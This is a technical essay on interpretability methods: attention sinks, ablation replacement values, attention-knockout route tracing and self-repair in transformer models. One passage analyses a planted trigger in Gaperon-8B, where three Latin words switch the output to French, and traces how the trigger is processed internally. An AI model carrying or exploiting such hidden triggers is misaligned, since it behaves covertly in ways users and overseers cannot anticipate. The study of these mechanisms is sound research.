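The sink survives when the first token's identity is deleted, but nearly disappears when that token's position encoding is changed. This agrees with the line-break test, although that test measured prediction quality and this one measures attention. The circuit isn't universal, since sinks also develop in many architectures that have no query bias and in some that have no explicit position encoding.

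Researchers also disagree about what a sink contributes. In the account above, its value is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the output. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) instead treats the sink as the source of a constant, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes as nearly the same vector added to the attention output at every position and on every input, like a built-in bias. In the 2024 study, a GPT-2 model trained with explicit bias terms in its attention layers didn't develop massive activations.

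*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier intervention in which setting massive activations to zero severely degraded models, while setting them to their average did little harm. This supports the idea of a constant. As with the robot's marker token, the models depended on these values even though the values carried almost no information about the input.

Sinks and massive activations don't always occur together. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the training signal passing through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held three massive coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network. It concludes that a few coordinates carry the sink in Llama-3-8B, while models with LayerNorm, a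 different normalisation method, produce it elsewhere. An edit that removes the sink from one model may therefore leave it largely intact in another.

Completely removing a sink may also be the wrong way to test whether it is useful, because the result can depend on the strength of the intervention. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), fully removing sinks consistently lowered performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

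### Whether sink-heavy heads are spare

If a head gives most of its attention to a sink and writes almost nothing, removing it should do little harm. Some pruning studies have found this and treat such heads as spare capacity. Schallon (2026) disputes that interpretation in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*. In four BLOOM models, between 31% and 44% of heads had collapsed onto the first token, mostly at the same head numbers in each layer. Schallon regards this as a defect caused by ALiBi, BLOOM's method of representing position, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens.

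To repair the heads in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Schallon gave them new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero, so that they initially contributed nothing. Schallon then trained only these heads. The number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity on the training text improved from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 separate evaluation prompts it worsened from 21.45 to 28.76.

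Schallon attributes the worse result to specialisation in the new training text. A second version, trained on general web text, partly supports this. Its perplexity improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on unseen web text but rose to 29.59 on the evaluation prompts. However, the improvement on web text could come from extra training on similar text rather than from the recovered heads.

Schallon's proposed cause, steep distance penalties, is also doubtful because the paper's own formula gives the affected heads the gentlest penalties. In a layer of 16 heads, the penalty per token of distance is about 0.71 for the first head and 0.0039 for the last. The affected heads may be able to attend to a distant first token only because their penalties are gentle.

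The repair shows that collapsed heads can learn to attend elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the pruning results, which concern only what a head contributes to the model as trained.

### What each replacement value removes

A needed constant can also distort the ablation of ordinary heads. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, divide a head's output on an input $x$ into an average $\mu$ and a deviation that depends on the input:

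$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Replacing a head's output with zero removes both its mean over the dataset and the current input's deviation from that mean. Replacing the output with the mean removes only the deviation. Resampling, which inserts the head's output on a randomly chosen input, keeps the mean but substitutes that other input's deviation.

When an ablation replaces a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ if the replacement is zero, $\sigma^2$ if it is the mean, and $2\sigma^2$ if it is resampled. For a head that outputs 9 on half of its inputs and 11 on the rest, these come to 101, 1 and 2. Nearly all of the change from zeroing comes from removing the constant 10, although only the difference between 9 and 11 carries information. These figures measure the size of the edit, not the resulting drop in performance.

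Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt predictions. It can remove information about the input, which they call deletion, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or combine signals that never occurred together in training.

Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all of the component's information about that input. If two such replacements lead to different losses, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least harm:

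$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X, a),\, M(X))\big].$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M(X, a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two differ. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average over the expected losses of different constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

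There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains each constant for up to 1,000 steps and keeps the version with the lowest loss on separate validation examples.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation increased loss 11.1% as much as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean replacement and 17.7% as much as resampling. By their reasoning, spoofing caused the rest of the increase, which is most of the measured effect for all three common methods.

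The choice of ablation method also changes which components seem important. Li and Janson compared the component rankings from four methods with the ranking from counterfactual replacement, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The correlation with the counterfactual ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

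| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average and deviation | Nothing | The drop includes the loss of a needed constant |
| Dataset mean | Deviation | Average over the reference texts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | This input's deviation | Average, plus another input's deviation | The model may respond to the other input's content |
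| Counterfactual | Whatever differs between the paired inputs | Whatever they share | It hides the component's role in the shared part |
| Optimised constant | Deviation | The constant with the lowest loss found | It hides the need for a constant, and may encode a common answer |

The last risk is an uneven distribution of answers. If 70% of correct answers are "yes", an optimised constant could push the model towards "yes" and make the component look less important than it is.

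Which replacement method does the least damage depends on the model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced a random half of the individual numbers that heads output. Their replacements included zeros, means and each number's most frequent value, which they call its peak. In Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.05% to 51.30% with peak values, 49.71% with means and 48.03% with zeros. In an image model, these three methods gave nearly identical results.

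Resampling lowered Mistral's accuracy much more, to between 17.93% and 27.01%. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled values from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Values from other examples of the same task would probably be closer to the originals and lower accuracy less.

### When zero separates groups of heads and the mean doesn't

*Thinking Sparks!* shows how much the choice of intervention can affect a conclusion. Park and colleagues studied attention heads that become active when further training turns a language model into a reasoning model. In a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, they zeroed groups of about 5 to 10 heads and tested it on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the intact model scored 66.2.

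Zeroing the new reasoning heads lowered the score to 59.0, and zeroing heads that had been active only in the original model lowered it to 53.0. Zeroing heads associated with general-knowledge questions lowered it to 0.00. But in a pilot that used mean replacement instead of zeroing, ablating five reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five original heads.

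One explanation is that the groups differ mainly in the constants they supply. Park and colleagues emphasise another, that a suitable mean is hard to compute because the problems vary so much in length and content. A poor mean could itself do similar damage in both groups. The two experiments also differed in baseline score and number of heads, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

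Park and colleagues chose zeroing to see what happens when a group stops contributing altogether. They take a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal, not as a precise measure of what the group does. This use of zeroing is defensible as long as nobody interprets the drop as the amount of information lost.

The score of 0.00 calls for even more caution. Removing the general-knowledge heads produced this score on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. It looks more like the model could no longer produce usable answers than like it had lost a particular skill. In the related 7-billion-parameter model, removing the corresponding group lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5 and raised another mathematics score from 40.0 to 50.0. Park and colleagues report no results for mean replacement of the general-knowledge heads, which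 would have shown whether the collapse depended on the value zero.

### Activations outside the natural range

A less extreme replacement can still produce activations that the model never produces by itself, even when the replacement value comes from a natural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

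They measured such departures for three common intervention methods and found all three. A departure can be harmless, for example if it lies in a direction that later weights ignore. It can also activate a pathway that natural inputs never use, as they show with a small invented circuit. The circuit takes four numbers $h_1$ to $h_4$, and its three units compute

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
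$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

If the sum of the units is positive, the circuit assigns the input to class A.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
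| First B, shifted towards A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two A activations: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fifth row, adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the circuit answer A. That answer comes entirely from $u_3$, which is inactive for every natural input, so the intervention produces it through a mechanism the circuit doesn't normally use. The result therefore doesn't confirm that the difference carries the class.

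The last row shows mean replacement on the same circuit. Both natural A activations give the right answer, but their average gives a sum of 0, so the circuit no longer assigns it to class A. Fixing the activation at this average would therefore make every A input fail, even though fixing it at another constant, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), would keep them all correct. The average lies halfway between two natural activations, so closeness to natural values doesn't guarantee that a replacement is harmless.

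Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can change the answer in one context but not in another. They recommend repeating an intervention in different contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range. They offer no general rule for deciding which departures are harmful, because that depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### Telling damage from lost information

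Measuring loss on unrelated text, which is also a useful control for head ablations, is a quick first check. If the ablated target is a token, the researcher can mask whichever token occupies the same position in the other text. An ablation that harms all predictions equally hasn't necessarily made the activations abnormal, because a head can supply real information that is useful in many kinds of text.

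A content swap tests the attention target more directly. The researcher replaces the target with a different token in the same position, as Xiao and colleagues did with line breaks. If performance recovers, the model depended on having a token there, not on the original content. If performance stays as low as under masking, the content probably mattered.

The choice of substitute token needs some care. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced articles, prepositions and punctuation with line breaks, but they warn that a line break can have a structural meaning of its own. They suggest a rare token instead, though that may also produce unusual activations. Using two or three different substitutes guards against both problems.

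An attention sink can easily distort a comparison between tokens. In one Llama model, average attention to tokens 100 positions back was 3.7 times the average for tokens 5 positions back, because the sampled position was the first token of the text. A researcher who selects control tokens at random should therefore exclude the first token.

Comparing several replacement values helps to estimate how much of a drop comes from the intervention itself. If zeroing a head raises the loss by 2.0 nats, replacing its output with the mean raises it by 0.3, and using an optimised constant raises it by 0.2, then at most a tenth of the zeroing result comes from deleting information that varies with the input. If all three raise the loss by nearly 2.0, lost information is the more likely explanation, unless the search for the constant failed, which can make the head seem more informative than it is. These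 proportions apply to the loss that the constant was optimised to minimise and may not hold for accuracy.

The model's errors are often the most direct evidence of whether the intervention itself caused the drop. If an ablation only removes information about which name occurs twice, GPT-2 small should still complete an IOI sentence with a name, though often the wrong one. If it continues with an unrelated word or repeats itself, the ablation has probably damaged more than the choice between names. On multiple-choice questions, a model that has lost the relevant information can still guess, so a score near zero needs another explanation, such as unusable output or a remaining pathway in the model that favours a wrong answer.

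After resampling, the researcher can also check whether the model's wrong answers match the answer to the input that supplied the replacement. Suppose the replacement came from a sentence whose answer was "Anna", and the model now answers "Anna" instead of "Mary". The component carried information about the name, but part of the drop comes from inserting the wrong name rather than removing the right one.

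## Tracing the routes by which information leaves one token

If an attention knockout masked the right connections, and swapping the target's content hurts performance about as much as hiding the target does, then the drop reflects lost information. But it combines the effects of every route that information could have taken. The token that produces the answer can attend to the target directly. It can also attend to a relay token, an intermediate token that has already attended to the target and holds some of its content.

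A target can therefore be a bottleneck even if no single route out of it is. A researcher has to block each route separately to find out whether any one of them is a bottleneck.

### Three cuts around one target

The procedure uses three knockouts of the same target in the same layers. The first hides the target from all later tokens. The second hides it only from the answering token, the position where the model predicts the answer, which closes the direct route. The third hides it only from the tokens in between, which closes every relayed route because the first token in any relay chain has to read the target itself.

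The three drops together show how the routes interact, and the first knockout gives the joint drop. If hiding the target from only the answering token lowers performance nearly as much as hiding it from everything, the direct route is a bottleneck. If hiding it from only the tokens in between has that effect, the information depends on relays. If neither cut lowers performance much alone but the joint cut does, the routes are redundant. Large drops from both separate cuts suggest that each route carries something the other lacks.

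A researcher can then repeat the cuts in narrower windows of layers and smaller sets of heads. The order of the layers matters because a relay token can pass on only what it read in an earlier layer.

Another way to close the relayed routes is to stop the answering token from attending to the tokens in between. But the answering token would then also lose those tokens' own content, such as the rest of the question.

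### Where the name of a shape goes

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* applied these cuts to Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 36 layers of 32 heads. Each image was a strip of four panels, each containing a different shape with a capital letter inside. The image was followed by a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" and the start of a reply, "Answer:". The colon is the answering token. Seven tokens separate it from the name of the shape: the question mark, some formatting tokens and the word "Answer".

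The researchers kept only questions that the intact model answered correctly, so the baseline accuracy is 100%. Picking a panel at random would give 25%. The results come from 500 pairs of questions that they had not used to choose heads.

| Tokens that cannot attend to the shape's name | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All later tokens | 25.3% |
| Only the colon | 99.7% |
| Only the seven tokens in between | 90.6% |
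| All later tokens, with the preceding word hidden instead | 99.9% |

The separate drops are 0.3 and 9.4 points, and the joint drop is 74.7, so the interaction is

$$I = 74.7 - 0.3 - 9.4 = +65.0 .$$

The name is close to a bottleneck, because the model can only guess when no other token can read it. The routes out of it are redundant, since closing the direct route lowers accuracy by 0.3 points when the relays are open but by 65.3 points when they are closed. With only the relays open, the model still gets nearly every answer right, compared with about nine in ten with only the direct route open.

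If a researcher had only tested hiding the name from the colon, they would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the model hardly uses the shape's name. If they had only tested hiding it from all later tokens, they would have found the bottleneck but might have attributed it to the colon's attention.

The prompt's layout almost guarantees the bottleneck here. The name occurs once, after the image, and tokens can attend only backwards. Information about which shape the question asks about can therefore reach other tokens only if they attend to the name, directly or through other tokens. If accuracy had stayed well above 25%, the most likely explanation would have been a leak in the mask. The 25.3% accuracy is therefore mainly a check on the intervention, and the small effect of each partial cut is the more interesting finding.

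### The heads where the routes meet

Before the name's information leaves that token, the model converts it into a location, such as "the third panel". The researchers ran the model on two different images with two different questions and copied the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21, at the token that names the shape, from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). In 85.9% of cases, the recipient then gave the letter from its own image that stood in the panel where the donor's answer was. Copying random heads from the same layers had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. The 16 heads therefore supply the location, and the model reads the letter there afterwards.

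A different set of 16 heads, which the paper calls relay heads, collects this location at the colon. The researchers gave these heads the donor's values for different earlier tokens and counted how often the answer moved to the donor's panel. Replacing the values for the shape's name and all the tokens after it moved the answer in 87.5% of cases. Replacing only the name's values moved it in 47.3%, only the question mark's in 9.9%, and only those of any other single token in at most 0.2%. The question mark is the only token after the name with a clear effect of its own. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the other tokens hold partial copies of the location.

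Blocking these relay heads from the text, the cut used earlier as an example of a matched control, left only 7.8% of answers correct, while hiding the name from every head at the colon left 99.7% correct. The results are consistent because the relay-head cut also hides the tokens between the name and the colon. Both routes from the name end in these heads, so the cut blocks both, whereas closing either route alone leaves the other open.

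The size of that drop is harder to interpret. A model that had lost only the location should still get about 25% right by picking a panel at random, and 7.8% is far below that. The researchers also tracked a group of heads, known from other work, that attend to whatever part of an image the model is describing. When no later token could read the name, those heads attended to the right panel in 26.5% of cases, and the answer was right in 25.3%. With the relay heads blocked, they attended to the right panel in 19.1% of cases, but the answer was right in only 7.8%. In at least 11 cases out of 100, the heads attended to the right panel and the model still answered wrongly. Losing the rest of the prompt, including the instruction to answer with a letter, may account for some of these errors.

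A set of heads can also be too small. At the name's position, the researchers blocked 18 heads involved in matching the name to a panel from attending to the image, and 84.9% of answers survived. When they blocked every head at that position, 40.4% survived. They had selected the 18 because copying those heads' activations could redirect the answer, and a set can do that without including every head that does the matching.

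### A letter that the model reads twice

Once the location reaches the colon, the model still has to read the letter. The researchers found 32 heads at the colon that do this and called them gaze heads. Copying the donor's queries into these heads moved the answer to the donor's panel in 74.0% of cases. But blocking the same heads from attending to the image left 88.2% of answers correct.

Other heads at the colon were the most likely explanation, so the researchers kept the gaze heads blocked and repeated the search over all 1,152 heads in the model. The new sets of heads redirected the answer in at most 5.6% of cases, and blocking them as well lowered accuracy only to between 82.1% and 86.2%.

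The backup was in different tokens, those between the shape's name and the colon. They also read the letter from the image, and the colon could get it from them. Blocking only these tokens from the image left 96.4% of answers correct. Blocking both them and the gaze heads left 2.6% correct, an interaction of +82.0 points.

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the researchers' intervention at the colon could not have affected the tokens in between. They receive information from the letter in the intact model too. This backup therefore existed before the cut, and a search limited to heads at the answering token could not have found it.

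The guessing rate is also different here. A model that has the location of the correct panel but not its contents has to guess among the 21 letters the researchers used, so it would be right about 4.8% of the time. The surviving 2.6% is close to that rate and far from the 25% that applies when the model loses the location.

Blocking every head at the colon from the image left 98.5% of answers correct, while blocking only the 32 gaze heads left 88.2% correct. Because blocking every head removes strictly more information, lost information can't explain all of the 11.8-point drop from blocking the gaze heads. The remaining heads may have contributed by bringing back misleading content from the image.

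### Redundant routes along a list

The same researchers also asked the model for lists. The image had six panels, four of which held the requested shape, and the model wrote the letters of those four from left to right, separated by commas. At each comma, the model has to predict which panel comes next, which requires information about how much of the list it has already written.

That information comes mainly from the letter just written. When the researchers hid that letter from the last comma, the model repeated it in 67.8% of cases and gave the correct next letter in 27.4%. Hiding the colon instead left 99.8% of answers unchanged. A model that repeats an item has lost its place but is still reading letters from the right kind of panel.

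This route is redundant in two ways, which the last two rows of the table show alongside the earlier cases.

| Connections in the pair | First cut alone | Second cut alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape's name to the colon; to the tokens in between | 99.7% | 90.6% | 25.3% | +65.0 |
| Image to the gaze heads; to the tokens in between | 88.2% | 96.4% | 2.6% | +82.0 |
| Written letter to the comma in layers 0–24; in layers 20–35 | 96.9% | 96.9% | 27.4% | +66.4 |
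| Image to the written letter's token; to the comma | 91.4% | 98.6% | 18.2% | +71.8 |

In the third row, the model can use the same connection early or late. Each window covers more than a third of the network, yet ablating the connection in either window alone suggests that it hardly matters. Both windows include layers 20 to 24, so the model doesn't need to read the letter in those layers if it can read it earlier or later. In the last row, information about which panel the written letter came from can reach the comma through that letter's token or directly from the letter in the image.

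In the list task, a researcher can also easily mistake a high guessing rate for a surviving route. Hiding the shape's name from all later tokens left 66.4% of second answers unchanged, compared with 25.3% in the single-letter task. This difference doesn't establish that the name is no longer a bottleneck, because a model that ignored the name and moved one panel to the right of the first match would be correct 66.7% of the time. The images cycled through all 15 ways of placing four matching panels in six positions, and in 10 of them the panel just after the first match is also a match.

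The same arithmetic applies to the first letter of the list, since the leftmost panel matches in 10 of the 15 arrangements. Blocking the relay heads from the text left 66.8% of first answers correct. The paper suggests this is because the colon matches the question to the image by itself in the list task, and later experiments support a similar process at the comma. But always starting with the leftmost panel would give almost the same accuracy for the first letter. The model did show a bias toward that panel in the single-letter task, where 39.8% of its wrong answers after the main blocks came from it. Testing the model on images whose leftmost panel never matches would distinguish the two explanations.

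### Narrowing the route to a window of layers

The two windows that each left 96.9% of answers intact show why a sweep over layers needs a cut in all layers for comparison. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by applying the same mask in every layer, then in one layer at a time, and then in windows of three, five and seven layers centred on each layer. The windows reduce the chance of information leaking around a single blocked layer. If the cut in all layers is destructive while every local cut is mild, the paper calls the dependence distributed. If a narrow window causes a large drop, its layers are a candidate bottleneck.

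*Deneb-Vritra* gives an example of the second pattern in Laya, a 28-layer text encoder that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name and a description, and Laya computes the option's score at a marker token placed in front of it. Tokens in an encoder attend in both directions, so a complete cut has to cover both earlier and later tokens.

The researchers moved each name onto another option's description and counted how often the model still followed the name. A fine-tuned version of Laya made this mistake on 66.9% of 320 questions. Because following the name is an error, a cut that removes the route should lower this rate and improve the answers.

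| Layers in which a marker cannot attend to its option's name | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 12 to 15 | about 57% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| 18 to 21 | about 52% |
| All 28 | about 4% |

The two effective windows share layers 16 and 17. With the original names in place, the cut in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.0%, so it did little general damage. The direct route explains nearly all of the behaviour. When the researchers stopped the description tokens from reading the name in all 28 layers, mistakes did not fall, which rules those tokens out as relays.

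A separate test supports this timing. The researchers copied the marker's vector from a run with the original names into a run with the moved names, one layer at a time. On questions from two subject areas that they had not used to select components, this repaired 14% of the damage at layer 15 and 70% at layer 16, so the vector contained most of the necessary information by layer 16.

The paper concludes that the model reads the name redundantly across the window, because no single-layer cut reproduces the full effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since layers that contribute independently would produce the same pattern. Cutting layers 14 to 17 together reduced mistakes by 50.7 points, while cutting layer 16 alone reduced them by 41.2 and cutting layer 17 alone by at least 5. These figures show little sign of a positive interaction between layers.

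An effect concentrated in a few layers can still be spread across many heads. Ablating the most influential head changed the error rate by only 8.8 points, and the top ten heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. Testing heads one at a time would have revealed nothing that looked like a bottleneck.

Information can still flow along a route that rarely decides the answer. Two other versions of Laya, whose training included shuffled names, followed a moved name on only 11.2% and 15.9% of questions. When the researchers blocked the markers from the descriptions, the rate rose to between 56% and 58%. Information from the names was still reaching the markers, but the descriptions usually outweighed it. Cutting the name route alone could have prevented only the few mistakes these models still made, so the route would have seemed almost unused.

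### What "distributed" can mean

Shi and colleagues apply their rule to two models that control robots, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, the model with the low-information marker token. They measure how often the robot completes simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per group of tasks.

On a group of long tasks, hiding the image from the movement tokens in all layers lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 93.5% to 0.0%. Hiding it in only a narrow range of layers at a time lowered success to 4.0% in the worst case. Image information therefore reaches the movement tokens through a narrow range of layers. Hiding the text in all layers lowered success to 39.0%, but hiding it in a narrow range left success near the baseline, which is the pattern expected when information travels by routes distributed across layers.

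In OpenVLA, hiding the text in all layers lowered success on the same tasks from 58.0% to 0.0%, and a local cut at any one of several layers did the same. The model seems to need the text at several stages, which is a form of serial dependence. Shi and colleagues describe this information as more broadly distributed than in $\pi_{0.5}$, but their rule uses "distributed" for nearly the opposite pattern, the one found in $\pi_{0.5}$, where the text connection can lose any small range of layers and still work.

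The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ also show a relay. In a group of tasks that test whether the robot pursues the stated goal, hiding all text from the movement tokens did not lower the success rate, which was 96.5% against 96.0% without the ablation. Stopping the text and image tokens from attending to each other, however, lowered it to 11.5%. With the text hidden, the movement tokens could get the stated goal only through the image tokens, which had attended to the instruction earlier. Attention between text and image runs in both directions in this model, so image tokens can relay an instruction wherever it appears in the prompt.

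On the long tasks, separating text from image lowered success to 0.0%, but success rose to 71.5% when Shi and colleagues also hid the text from the movement tokens. An additional cut can't give the robot information, so missing information alone can't explain the zero. Text tokens processed without the image seem to have misled the movement tokens, and hiding them seems to have removed the problem. As with the gaze heads, when a wider cut does less harm than a narrower one, the drop from the narrower cut may reflect more than lost information.

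Defining the target precisely matters here too. Hiding all text from the movement tokens lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s performance by an average of 13.75 percentage points across four groups of tasks, while hiding only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3. Formatting tokens, including the marker, apparently contributed to the larger drop, so calling it the effect of removing language would overstate the instruction's role.

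### A bottleneck at the receiving end

In the single-letter task, the source token was the bottleneck because it alone held the shape's name. Information that starts in many tokens can also converge on one. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found such a case in Gaperon-8B, a text-only model. During training, its developers had planted a harmless trigger that makes the model continue in French when three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all, follow an English text.

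The researchers replaced the whole vector at the last position, one layer at a time, with the vector from a run with a corrupted trigger, and measured how much of the shift from English to French disappeared. When they corrupted the trigger with random noise, the replacement removed more than 100% of the shift at every layer, pushing the output even further from French than in the corrupted run. When they used common English words instead, the replacement removed about 95%. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens had almost no effect.

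Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the whole process runs through the last position, with no parallel path through other tokens. This is less surprising in late layers than in early ones. The model computes its next word from the vector at the last position, so after the final layer every behaviour depends on that vector alone. The result is more informative for early layers, because later heads could in principle have read the other trigger tokens again, but they did not make up for the loss.

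The heads that bring the trigger together lie mostly in layers 3 to 6. None accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. As in Laya, the dependence is concentrated in a few positions but spread across many heads.

This test also removes much more than an attention knockout does, because replacing the whole vector erases all the information at the last position, including information about the English text before the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues report that corrupting this position can make the output nonsensical with either method, so some of the measured effect may come from general damage.

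In 6 of 10 test outputs, the random noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense instead of English. It also distorted the timing. Restoring the original vector at the last position in layer 3 recovered 1% of the French signal after noise, but 47% after the substitution of English words. The noise had evidently left the other trigger tokens so abnormal that the heads in the next few layers could not finish combining them. Where the two methods disagree, substituting ordinary words is the safer guide to where information travels.

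### Routes that the cut leaves open

Blocking one token from attending to another can have no effect even when the answer depends on information in the other token. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* compared prompts with the question after the image and prompts with it before. In both, the researchers blocked the final position of Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the question in all 36 layers and measured accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items.

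When the question came after the image, the cut lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points from 58.8%. When the question came first, accuracy changed by only 0.4 points from 57.6%. Blocking the image did not change accuracy in the first arrangement but lowered it by 9.6 points in the second. Blocking a random stretch of text of the same size changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

The paper takes this to mean that the model computes its answer from the question only when the question follows the image. But the knockout tests only whether the final position reads the question directly. When the question comes first, every image token can attend to it, and other measurements in the paper show that the image tokens shift towards the concepts it mentions. The final position may therefore receive part of the question through the image tokens. If so, blocking the image removes both the image information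 and the part of the question relayed through it, and the 9.6-point drop doesn't show how much each loss contributes.

Hiding the question from all later tokens would show how much the model depends on it in that arrangement. Hiding it only from the image tokens would show how much of that dependence is on information passed through them. Without these tests, the 0.4-point change, like the 99.7% in the single-letter task, is evidence about only one route.

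Information can also travel through words the model has already written, and masking attention to the original target cannot block this route. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studies the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. One of its methods suppresses attention to a single sentence and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change.

Suppose a model generates a text in which it calculates that $x = 4$ in the third sentence and uses that value in the fifth. If a researcher then hides the third sentence from every later token, the fifth still contains the number 4, because the model wrote it while it could see the third. A small change after the knockout may therefore mean that the third sentence was unimportant, or that its result is still available in the fifth.

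Removing the sentence and letting the model write the rest again avoids this problem. *Thought Anchors* does this with 100 continuations and compares the final answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a sentence with a different meaning. But the model can still write the removed step a few sentences later. A follow-up by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), *Thought Branches*, therefore resamples repeatedly to keep similar content from coming back. Important planning statements tended to return after removal, so removing them only once would have made them look dispensable. Keeping them out had large effects.

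## How the rest of the network compensates for a removed component

A reasoning model can recover a deleted sentence by writing it again, but a model can also compensate within a single forward pass. Every component after the ablated one receives a different input and may produce a different output. If those changes favour the right answer, performance drops by less than the ablated component had been contributing. This kind of self-repair kept GPT-2 small working after Wang and colleagues removed its three name mover heads.

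### Direct effect and total effect

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the right answer's logit is a sum with one term per component, apart from a rescaling step just before the final matrix. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum, which is how much it raises or lowers the logit while every other component keeps its intact output. An ordinary ablation measures the component's total effect, which is the change in the logit after all later components recompute in response to the ablation.

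In this invented example, a researcher removes head A:

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | Intact | A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A later MLP | −0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | +1.7 | +1.7 | 0 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

Head A's direct effect is 2.0, but removing it costs only 0.8. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

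$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2,$$

where DE is the direct effect of the ablated head. Half of the repair comes from head B, which now supports the answer more. The other half comes from the MLP, which now opposes it less. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, although they mean quite different things.

The drop can also be larger than the head's direct effect. If removing head A had caused a drop of 3.5, later components must have depended on its output. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers often have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, which makes sense if their role is to provide input to later layers. Repair and breakage can cancel out, so a drop of exactly 2.0 wouldn't show that the later components had stayed the same.

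Only components at the last position can have a direct effect. An earlier attention target has none, because attention heads have to carry its information to the last position. When a researcher hides a target, the heads at the last position that were attending to it are the first whose direct effects change.

### The discovery of backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found self-repair by accident. They removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any copies, and the small drop in performance surprised them. They then repeated their path patching on the damaged model to see which heads now affected the logits directly, and called the eight with the largest influence "backup name movers".

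In the intact model, these eight heads behaved differently from one another. Four resembled ordinary name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. One favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and another copied the subject of the clause, which is also the repeated name. These last two were therefore copying the wrong answer before the ablation, so the term "backup" fits the eight heads better after the ablation than before it.

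Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause this compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could favor the development of backup components.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

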